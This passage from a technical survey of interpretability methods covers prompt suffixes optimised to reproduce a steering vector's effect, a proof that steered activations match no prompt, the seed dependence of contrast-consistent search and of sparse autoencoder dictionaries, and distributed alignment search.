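At a strength of 1, restricting the search to tokens clearly reduced success. This could be because the token search got stuck in a local optimum, or because no suffix of real tokens comes any closer. Converting the continuous suffixes to their nearest tokens gave text that never produced a German answer.

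The last row is more surprising, because the closer match gave worse behaviour. Many of the failures were empty answers, and Akar suggests that a strength of 2 pushes Qwen's activations to values from which it cannot produce text. If so, the problem is the target, and the token search would have given better results partly because it matched the target less closely, much as beam search gave usable translations because it failed to find the empty one. One could test this by adding the vectors directly to Qwen at the same strength and checking whether it also gives empty answers.

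### Equal losses but different prompts

Akar also looked for a single suffix that worked for many questions. He minimised the total loss over 20 training questions and tested the suffix on 30 new ones. In some runs, he stopped halfway, at step 125, asked another language model to rewrite the garbled suffix as fluent text of the same length, and continued the search from the rewritten version. The table gives the share of German answers for suffixes he optimised on Gemma 2 2B and, where he reports it, the share for the same suffixes on Gemma 2 9B.

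| Treatment of the suffix | New questions, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 rewrites it halfway | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B rewrites it halfway | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 rewrites it only at the end | 70.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B rewrites it only at the end | 0.0% | – |

The loss jumped when the other model rewrote the suffix and then fell again, but it did not end significantly lower than in the run without rewriting. Akar suggests that the interruption may help the search explore new suffixes. If it had freed the search from a poor local optimum, however, the final loss should have been lower. A better explanation is that many suffixes have similar losses, and that rewriting led the search to one that also worked elsewhere. Success rates on the training questions were also similar, at 90 per cent without rewriting and 95 per cent when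 GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix. The difference became obvious only on new questions and another model.

The improvement from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent amounts to seven questions, and each figure comes from a single search, so chance may account for some of it. Chance is less likely to explain the results on Gemma 2 9B, where both rewritten suffixes succeeded every time and the original almost never did. Akar tested the original suffix on the training questions and the rewritten ones on the new questions, so the comparison on that model is not quite even. He considers the training questions easier, which would favour the original.

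Rewriting the suffix only at the end was no better than leaving it alone, and with the weaker rewriter it eliminated its effect. A readable version was therefore useful as a starting point for further search, but could not replace it. Melamed and colleagues found something similar when they combined GPT-4's guesses with further optimisation.

Starting from readable text did not help in another experiment, where Akar optimised a separate suffix for each question and replaced the row of x's with "Please answer in German". Success stayed at 86.7 per cent on Gemma 2 2B and 100 per cent on Llama 3.2 3B, and fell slightly on two Qwen models, from 96.7 per cent to 90.0 on one and 93.3 on the other. These rates left little room for improvement. The experiment also tested each suffix only on the question it was optimised for, so it would have missed the kind of benefit that rewriting brought. The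 success rate of the unoptimised instruction would be a useful baseline, since a chat model may well follow it as written.

It is unclear whether longer runs would have changed these results. In the search for a shared German suffix, the loss changed little after about 100 of the 250 steps. The search may have reached a local optimum, helpful swaps may have become too rare to find quickly, or there may not be a much better suffix.

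### The argument that no prompt matches exactly

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for practically any steering vector, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does. The mapping from prompts to activations would be surjective if prompts could produce every point in the activation space. But a model's context window allows only a finite number of prompts, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could match the steered activations only if adding the steering vector to one of these points landed exactly on another.

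To turn this into a proof, Mishra and colleagues take a steered activation r̃ and the activation r′ of some candidate prompt. Both depend on the model's weights Θ, and the squared distance between them is

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r̃(Θ)‖²

Two further steps complete the argument:

1. The function g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights have no chance of hitting.
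2. For each pair of prompts, Mishra and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which g is not zero. It is therefore not zero everywhere, and the probability of an exact match is zero.

There are finitely many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random steering vectors and for vectors that, like Akar's, are differences between average activations. They also show that if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

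The proof assumes that the model uses smooth non-linear functions, which rules out plain rectifiers, and that its weights start from a continuous random distribution. Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that ordinary training does not create coincidences. For differences between averages, the example prompts must vary in length and must not all share a token at the same position. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, although computers round activations to a limited number of digits, and it does not cover continuous embeddings.

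These assumptions are mostly reasonable, but the theorem for random vectors can't be used to tell a powerful steering vector from a negligible disturbance, because it applies however short the vector is. A random change of one part in a billion to the activations would have practically no effect on a model's answers, yet it would almost surely produce activations that no prompt reproduces exactly.

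The result also doesn't show how close a prompt can come to matching a given activation. If activations were single numbers between 0 and 1, and prompts could reach a million evenly spaced values, a random number would almost surely differ from all of them but lie within about half a millionth of the nearest. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the reachable points could be much further apart, so the only way to find out how close prompts can come is to measure it. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

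### The search for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small language models with an inversion method called SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. This works because these models process text from left to right, so an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, SipIt needs at most a million trials to recover a ten-token prompt, while trying every combination would take up to 10⁵⁰.

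SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token came close to matching. This failure is more informative than a typical search's because SipIt tries every possible first token. The failure therefore rules out any prompt that reproduces the steered activations from the first position onwards, though not a longer prompt whose later tokens produce them.

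Mishra and colleagues then forced SipIt to choose the closest token at each position. This usually rebuilt the original prompt, which produced an unsteered answer. Steering had therefore moved the activations less than changing a token would have, yet it had changed the model's behaviour. Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, so the nearest prompt can differ from the steered activations in the direction that affects behaviour.

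Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts by placing up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a question. In one Llama model, the behaviour began to appear with 32 or more examples, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word when instructed to, but its activations still did not match. These tests cover only a few kinds of prompt, and Mishra and colleagues accept that failing to find a matching prompt does not prove that none exists.

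### Matching activations and matching behaviour

Akar's results and the theorem are compatible because they concern different claims. None of his suffixes, even the continuous ones, matched its target exactly. He counted a suffix as successful if the model answered in German, which many different activations can cause. Mishra and colleagues require every number in the activation vector to equal the corresponding number in the target.

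The two studies also steer at different positions. Mishra and colleagues add the vector at every token, including those of the question. A suffix cannot reproduce this, because it cannot affect activations at earlier tokens. Akar steers only at the formatting tokens, which come after the suffix and so can be affected by it.

One of his experiments suggests that the choice of positions to match matters. He placed the optimised text before the question, where it can also affect the question's activations. When the search had to match only the formatting tokens, 60.0 per cent of answers were in German. When it also had to match the question's tokens, the figure fell to 33.3 per cent. The second target copies steering more completely, but searching for it reproduced the effect of steering less well.

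Akar also tried to turn the suffixes back into steering vectors. For each question, he measured how much the suffix had changed the activations at the formatting tokens, then removed the suffix and added this change directly. Only 50.0 per cent of answers were in German, compared with 86.7 per cent for the suffixes themselves. Doubling the change raised the figure to 63.3 per cent, and using double the average change across all 30 questions raised it to 80.0 per cent. The formatting tokens therefore account for much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. While writing its answer, a model can also attend to the suffix directly, which is impossible once the suffix is removed.

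How broadly a researcher defines the behaviour also affects the result. In a preliminary attempt, Mishra and colleagues failed to reproduce particular steered answers with up to 15 continuous embeddings, whereas Akar's 20 continuous embeddings usually produced German. Reproducing a particular answer is a much stricter requirement than producing any answer in a given language, and the two experiments also used different objectives.

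Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with a steering vector is not evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour. They are right that this success does not imply that such a prompt exists, since the vector may rely on activations that no prompt comes near. But their theorem does not rule out such a prompt. For example, a prompt that asks for German answers can produce them whether or not it reproduces the activations of a steered model.

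## Searching for directions without labels

Some subspace searches have no labels to show which directions are right. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search looks for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones, while a sparse autoencoder looks for thousands of directions at once. Either search can return different directions from different random seeds, and without labels it is hard to tell which to trust.

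### How contrast-consistent search scores a direction

For each question with "Yes" and with "No" attached, Burns and colleagues record the activation vector at the last token. Every "Yes" vector contains whatever the word "Yes" contributes, so they subtract the average "Yes" vector from all of them and treat the "No" vectors in the same way. A direction θ and a constant b then turn an activation vector φ into a probability that the statement is true:

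p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·φ + b)))

The loss for each question is the sum of the consistency term, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², and the confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)². The table gives a worked example for one question, where a score is the value of θ·φ + b.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
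| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.36 |

Burns and colleagues obtain an answer by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The average is 0.81 in the first row, which gives "Yes", and 0.19 in the second, which gives "No". The loss is the same in both rows because it is lower for firm and consistent answers, whether or not they are correct.

The loss does not fix which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues try both and report the higher accuracy. This raises even a random direction's accuracy slightly above 50 per cent. A random direction is therefore a useful baseline, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes one alongside contrast-consistent search. In principle, logic could identify the "true" end without labels. If statements A and B fall at opposite ends, one of them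 is false, so the combined statement "A and B" must fall at the false end.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method's average accuracy was 71.2 per cent. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were 67.2 per cent accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7 per cent accurate.

### Two minima and the lowest-loss rule

For each question, the search has to treat one of the two statements as false. Reversing that choice later means moving both probabilities through one half, where the confidence term is large. This can create separate minima that correspond to quite different features.

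Suppose activations have two coordinates. In the "Yes" vector, the first coordinate is 3 if "Yes" is correct and −3 if it is not. The second is 4 for half of the questions and −4 for the rest, for a reason unrelated to which answer is correct. Each "No" vector is the negative of the "Yes" vector, so with b = 0 the probabilities add up to one and only the confidence term contributes to the loss. If θ has length 1, the average losses are as follows.

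| Direction θ | What it separates | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | True from false | 0.0022 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | A mixture of both | 0.125 |
| (0, 1) | The two unrelated groups | 0.0003 |

The first and last directions are both local minima, and (0.8, 0.6) is the local maximum between them. From uniformly random starts, 41 per cent of searches end at the truth direction or its reverse, and the other 59 per cent end at the unrelated feature.

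Keeping the lowest-loss run out of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, is a sensible precaution if the right direction has the lowest loss. In the made-up example it does harm, because the unrelated feature has the lower loss. A single run finds the truth 41 per cent of the time, but the best of ten does so only about once in 7,500 attempts. (In the actual method θ can also grow longer, which brings the loss close to zero in both directions, so the loss then hardly distinguishes them.)

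### Thirty starts on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem measured how much the starting point matters. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using nine datasets and 30 random starts, and read the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. The table shows the accuracy for some of these datasets and the result of an eigenvalue method that needs no random start. In SNLI, RTE and EntailmentBank, the task is to judge whether one statement follows from others. In COPA, it is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

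| Dataset and token | Worst start | Median | Best start | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| SNLI, answer | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48% | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| COPA, answer | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| RTE, full stop | 45% | 57% | 68% | 58% |

On Amazon reviews, and on simple statements about cities or numbers, the starting point made almost no difference. On SNLI, a researcher who ran the search only once could have concluded either that the model represents the answer well or that it does not represent it at all. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the bad runs also had higher losses. If so, keeping only the run with the lowest loss would have excluded them.

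Schouten and Bloem tested what each term contributes by removing one at a time on five datasets where the method worked well. Average accuracy was still between 81 and 100 per cent without the consistency term, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent without the confidence term. Accuracy stayed low even when they excluded the trivial solution by other means, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that solution.

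Their explanation is that the confidence term makes the search favour directions along which the activations vary a lot, since only these allow large scores. With the confidence term alone, the directions found on a set of film reviews had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The method therefore works best when the difference between true and false is prominent in the activations.

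### What a closed-form solution removes

The eigenvalue method follows from this explanation. Let the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ be the centred activation vectors for the two answers, let X contain all of them, and let C = X⁺ + X⁻. Along a contrast-consistent direction n, the two scores for each question should cancel, so Cn should be close to zero. But Cn is also close to zero along any direction in which the activations hardly vary. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for a direction in which C varies much less than X does:

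(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

A direction that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector, and λ is its eigenvalue. The best direction has the most negative λ. A second version uses the ratio of the variations instead of their difference.

Both versions have a closed-form solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start, a step size or the length of the run, but it is no more accurate. Where contrast-consistent search was reliable, both versions had almost the same accuracy as it did. Elsewhere, they generally fell between its worst and best runs. On the SNLI answers, the difference version reached 82 per cent and the ratio version 73 per cent, both below the median run.

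It also leaves the objective biased towards prominent features. In the two-coordinate example, C is zero. In the difference version, the eigenvalue per question is −18 for the truth direction and −32 for the unrelated one, so this version always returns the unrelated feature. In the ratio version, both eigenvalues are zero, so it does not separate the two directions.

Researchers can look for such cases in the full list of eigenvalues. When the data isolate a single feature, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it did for Amazon reviews. On datasets where contrast-consistent search was unreliable, the eigenvalues were closer together. For COPA, two stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the strongest scores on the top eigenvector and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answers with 70 per cent accuracy, slightly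 better than the best of the 30 earlier runs. The model represented the answer, but the contrast pairs also differed in sentiment, which was more prominent. Identifying the second eigenvector as the useful one still required labels.

An older closed-form method, which uses the top principal component, shows the same weakness. This component is the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" vectors vary most. When Burns and colleagues tried it, its average accuracy was 70.1 per cent, close to the 71.2 per cent of their full method. But when Schouten and Bloem applied it at the full stop, its accuracy was only 51 to 56 per cent on three datasets where the eigenvalue method reached at least 93 per cent. A lower-ranked component reached at least 92 per cent on each of these datasets.

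### Why restarts cannot identify the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth, however well the search works. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of words. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence term is also zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is h.

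Their second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. It uses a corrected loss, because the original confidence term rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. Farquhar and colleagues replace that term with

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for some questions reverses the answers to those questions but changes neither this term nor the consistency term. Choosing which questions to reverse can therefore turn any probe into one with any desired set of answers and exactly the same loss.

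Restarting the search cannot break such a tie. The correct answers and countless incorrect ones have the same score, so even a search that always found the global optimum could return an incorrect one.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that such probes may not be expressible as a direction in activation space, and that a search may never find them. The first limitation matters little for small datasets. For example, 600 questions with one wording give 1,200 activation vectors, which are too few to span a 4,096-dimensional activation space. Unless the vectors have linear dependencies beyond those that centring creates, some direction will produce any given set of answers with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No". Most of these sets would be meaningless, and the directions that produce them would fail on held-out questions. A direction that tracks a real but irrelevant feature could still pass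 if the model represents that feature consistently.

### Features that the search found instead of truth

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to their prompts. They used 50 random starts per experiment and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss. In one test, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and ended half of the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many runs of contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Others did not, although the runs differed only in their starting direction.

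In a more realistic prompt, a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. Most probes then predicted Alice's opinion. As Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could do this without finding a representation of her beliefs, by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

In another test, the prompt said that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the runs predicted her wrong answers on that topic, and the rest predicted the correct ones. The starting point affected which answers a run predicted, but the experimenters could tell the two groups apart only because they had designed the feature and knew the correct answers. On one other model, T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt stated it several times.

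Other unlabelled methods often made the same mistakes as contrast-consistent search. The top principal component and a simple clustering method both picked out the words "Banana" and "Shed", and the principal component agreed with the search more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This is further evidence that the search succeeds when truth is prominent in the activations, rather than because its loss captures something special about truth.

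### Matching the latents of two sparse autoencoders

The latents of a sparse autoencoder together form a dictionary. For an activation vector a, the autoencoder computes a list of latent activations z and a reconstruction â:

z = σ(Wa + b) and â = Dz + c

Each row of the encoder W detects one latent, and the corresponding column of the decoder D is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces ‖a − â‖² while the function σ or a penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps only the k largest entries.

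Before comparing two dictionaries, researchers have to match their latents, because reordering the latents changes nothing about the result. Latent 5 in one run may be latent 900 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose two dictionaries have two latents each, with these similarities:

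| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both A1 and A2 are most similar to B1. But pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives a total of 1.65, so the algorithm selects that pairing.

Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so shared latents can still differ considerably. Two random directions in a large activation space, however, would be almost perpendicular.

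### How many latents reappear

Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42 per cent. Both Pythia autoencoders were trained on the same text in the same order, so the difference came from their random starting weights. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the latents in one still appeared in none of the other eight.

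Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting its activations. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who searched a single dictionary for this concept and found nothing could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent it.

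In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They let several latents share a match, but one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm gave almost identical results. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent.

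The average latent had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30 and 42 per cent, since all three describe pairs of runs. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and required only the decoder directions to match. Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

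### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues next removed latents and measured the damage. Unstable latents, those that almost never reappeared, were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

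Unstable latents also tended to respond to simpler patterns. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9 per cent of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of stable ones. This makes seed dependence less worrying when explaining a model's typical behaviour, but it is less reassuring when searching for a rare behaviour, because a latent that matters in one text out of a million would hardly affect these averages.

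The individual directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned was much more reproducible. The main axes of the unstable latents from one run captured most of the variation among the unstable latents from other runs. The subspace was fairly large, with an effective dimension about 59 to 65 per cent of that of the full activation space, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents.

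A three-dimensional example shows how dictionaries can share a subspace but no latents. One dictionary contains the three coordinate axes. The other contains

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These vectors also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so either set can reconstruct any point exactly. But the highest similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 0.67, just below the threshold, so a researcher would report that the dictionaries have nothing in common. If the activations lie mostly along the coordinate axes, the first dictionary needs fewer active latents and training should favour it. If they spread evenly in all directions, neither dictionary has an advantage. (The example ignores the usual rule that latent activations cannot be negative.)

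### Failed search or several good answers

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex loss and its many local optima. A non-convex loss can have such optima, but low agreement between runs does not show whether some scored worse than others. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents if training finds the optimum, all optima contain the same latents, and the data and loss meet some standard conditions. Disagreement could therefore come from a failed search or from an objective whose optima contain different latents.

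Stopping training too early explains part of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for longer, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared small training runs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference run that used 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score is poor evidence that the latents have settled.

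There is more direct evidence that several dictionaries may be about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new dictionaries from those most likely to reappear, and trained these dictionaries briefly. They reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries, with far fewer unstable latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents and interprets the dictionaries as equally valid. Equal validity also requires similar scores, because two badly trained dictionaries could have low similarity too.

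The objective affects how much runs agree. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the latent activations, had 0.3 per cent unstable latents, compared with 9.8 per cent for a TopK version with about as many active latents. But the older type gave a less complete account of the activations, explaining 83.3 per cent of their variation instead of 89.2 per cent.

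Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary can leave room for disagreement, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation vector (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of the last two, but it is also 1.4 times the sum of the first two. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, yet they name different concepts. This cannot happen if every relevant combination of latents z satisfies

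(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. The difference between the two descriptions is a non-zero z for which Dz = 0, so it violates the condition. Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data, and they changed the autoencoder's design in ways that improved both stability and reconstruction. Some of the instability therefore comes from the design of current autoencoders and not from the models under study.

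Paulo and Belrose conclude more broadly that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model uses. Agreement between runs falls as dictionaries grow, which gives this view some support. If a model had a fixed list of features and small dictionaries captured different parts of it, larger dictionaries should overlap more. But agreement could also fall because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, and different runs may split them differently.

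Runs can disagree even when a true list of directions exists. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations generated from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, including 20 that lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly.

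## Searching for subspaces by intervention

A probe or dictionary trained without labels can find patterns in a network's activations that the network may not use. To test whether it does, researchers can change part of an activation vector while the network runs and see how the output changes. A search based on these interventions has a clearer target, because a hypothesis about the network specifies what each output should be. The search can still miss a subspace that exists, or find one that produces the right outputs by a route the network doesn't normally use.

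### An interchange intervention

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. A natural algorithm checks each equality separately, then compares the results. An interchange intervention can test whether the network has an internal variable for one of these equalities, such as w = x.

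Suppose a made-up network for this task has two hidden activations. The activation h₁ is 1 if w = x and −1 otherwise, h₂ does the same for y and z, and the network answers "true" if h₁h₂ is positive. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (A, B, C, C). The activations are (−1, 1) and the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, (D, D, E, F). The activations are (1, −1).
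3. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if its result for w = x came from the source. Both equalities would then hold, so the answer would be "true".
4. Run the base again, but with h₁ copied from the source. The activations are (1, 1) and the network answers "true", as predicted.

If the experimenter instead copies both activations, they become (1, −1) and the network outputs "false", so the whole layer fails a test that h₁ passes.

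Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. At 100 per cent, the copied part behaves exactly like the hypothesised variable on the pairs tested.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, the rotation method of Geiger and colleagues from the first section, makes the same kind of swap but copies k coordinates along rotated axes instead of whole units. An orthogonal matrix R sets the rotation, changing the axes without stretching the space.

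Gradient descent adjusts R to minimise the loss

L(R) = −Σ log p(y* | b, s, R)

where y* is the algorithm's answer for base b and source s, and p is the probability that the network gives this answer after the swap. The sum runs over all training pairs.

The experimenter has to choose the layer and k, so Geiger and colleagues ran the search for several combinations. The table shows the accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer when they looked for both equality variables at once. The answers were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time.

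| Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 54% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 57% | 50% |

Accuracy rises with k, the number of coordinates assigned to each variable, but the claim about where each variable is represented becomes less specific. When k is 8, the search divides the entire 16-dimensional space between the two variables.

Geiger and colleagues also tried every block of neighbouring units in the first layer without any rotation, and the best block reached only 60 per cent accuracy. When they rounded the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of individual units, accuracy was 73 per cent. The block search had missed this better set of units because it considered only units next to each other.

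The rotation search can find different local optima depending on its starting matrix, so Geiger and colleagues kept the best of three runs. However, a bad start is unlikely to explain the low accuracy in layer 3, because accuracy again dropped substantially in that layer when Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

A subspace can behave like a variable with high accuracy and still represent something else. In a second experiment, BERT had to classify whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The search found a subspace that behaved perfectly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside this subspace and found a part that behaved like the identity of one of the words, with an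 accuracy of 97 to 98 per cent. The full subspace stored the identities of both words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

The same test on the equality network reached only about 50 per cent, and they concluded that this network stores the relation but not the objects. The claim that the objects are absent is only as reliable as the search inside the subspace.

### Which pairs tell subspaces apart

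The choice of base and source pairs determines which subspaces the search can distinguish. In the made-up network, an experimenter looking for the variable w = x could copy h₁, both activations or nothing. Whether each choice passes depends on which equality results differ between source and base.

| Results that differ | Copy h₁ | Copy both | Copy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pass | Pass | Pass |
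| Only w = x | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Only y = z | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Both | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If all four kinds of pair are equally common, copying h₁ is 100 per cent accurate and the other two choices are 50 per cent accurate. But an experimenter might use only pairs that differ in w = x, to isolate that variable. Copying the whole layer is then also 100 per cent accurate, so accuracy no longer favours h₁. Showing that a subspace carries only the variable requires pairs that differ in other respects too.

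Correlations within the inputs can cause a different error. If both equalities held in half of the inputs and neither held in the rest, h₁ and h₂ would always be equal. Copying h₂ would then pass every test for w = x, so the search could return the variable for the wrong pair of objects.

Sutter and colleagues avoided both problems in their version of the experiment. They made each equality hold half the time. They swapped the variable for w = x in a third of the tests, the one for y = z in another third, and both in the rest. If they drew the inputs independently, all four kinds of pair in the table were equally common.

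Experimenters have less freedom with language. A random swap of words could pair "car" with "tree", and it is unclear what the algorithm should output for that pair. Geiger and colleagues therefore sampled only pairs in which one word is more general than the other. The accuracy they report for BERT applies to such pairs and does not show how the subspace behaves for unrelated words.

### When a failed search looks like missing structure

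A rotation can only find variables that lie in a linear subspace, and a network may not store them that way. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network that can map activations to new coordinates and back. Adding layers makes this map more flexible.

They tested it on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the map to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other name. They looked for this variable in five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random training seed.

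The flexible map reached perfect accuracy on three of the five models. A fourth had never learned the task. The fifth had learned it, but the search found no good alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they trained the map poorly, because limited computing resources had kept them from tuning its settings. If they had trained it well, the result would mean that the fifth model solves the task by a different method from the others.

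Their suspicion is plausible, since the same kind of map succeeded even on untrained models, but they did not confirm it. That model's activations may also be unusually hard to map. More restarts and longer runs would help separate the two explanations.

Other runs show that this kind of search can easily appear to fail because of settings unrelated to how the model works. On an untrained Pythia-31M, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps of a 7,800-step run, then suddenly dropped. An experimenter who stopped at 5,500 steps would have reported that the variable was missing. For the smaller models, the search also needed a higher learning rate and more precise arithmetic to converge.

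A map can also be too weak to fit its training data. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only variable is the first object, w. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, even with the flexible map. Accuracy on the 1.28 million training pairs never exceeded 55 per cent either, so poor generalisation does not explain the result. When trained on only 1,000 pairs, the map reached over 99 per cent accuracy on them.

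The network had kept the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But among inputs with the same two equality results, the closest activation vectors in the first layer were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.085 for the inputs. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to separate so many nearly identical vectors. A low interchange accuracy can therefore mean that the variable is absent, that the map cannot express it, or that training has not found the right map.

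### Maps that succeed almost everywhere

If a more flexible map makes false negatives less likely, it might seem best to use the most flexible one available. Sutter and colleagues prove that this would make success meaningless. Under fairly mild assumptions, some reversible map gives any algorithm that solves a task perfect accuracy on any network that solves it. The idea of the proof is to build a lookup table:

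1. Every input produces a different activation vector, so the vector identifies the input.
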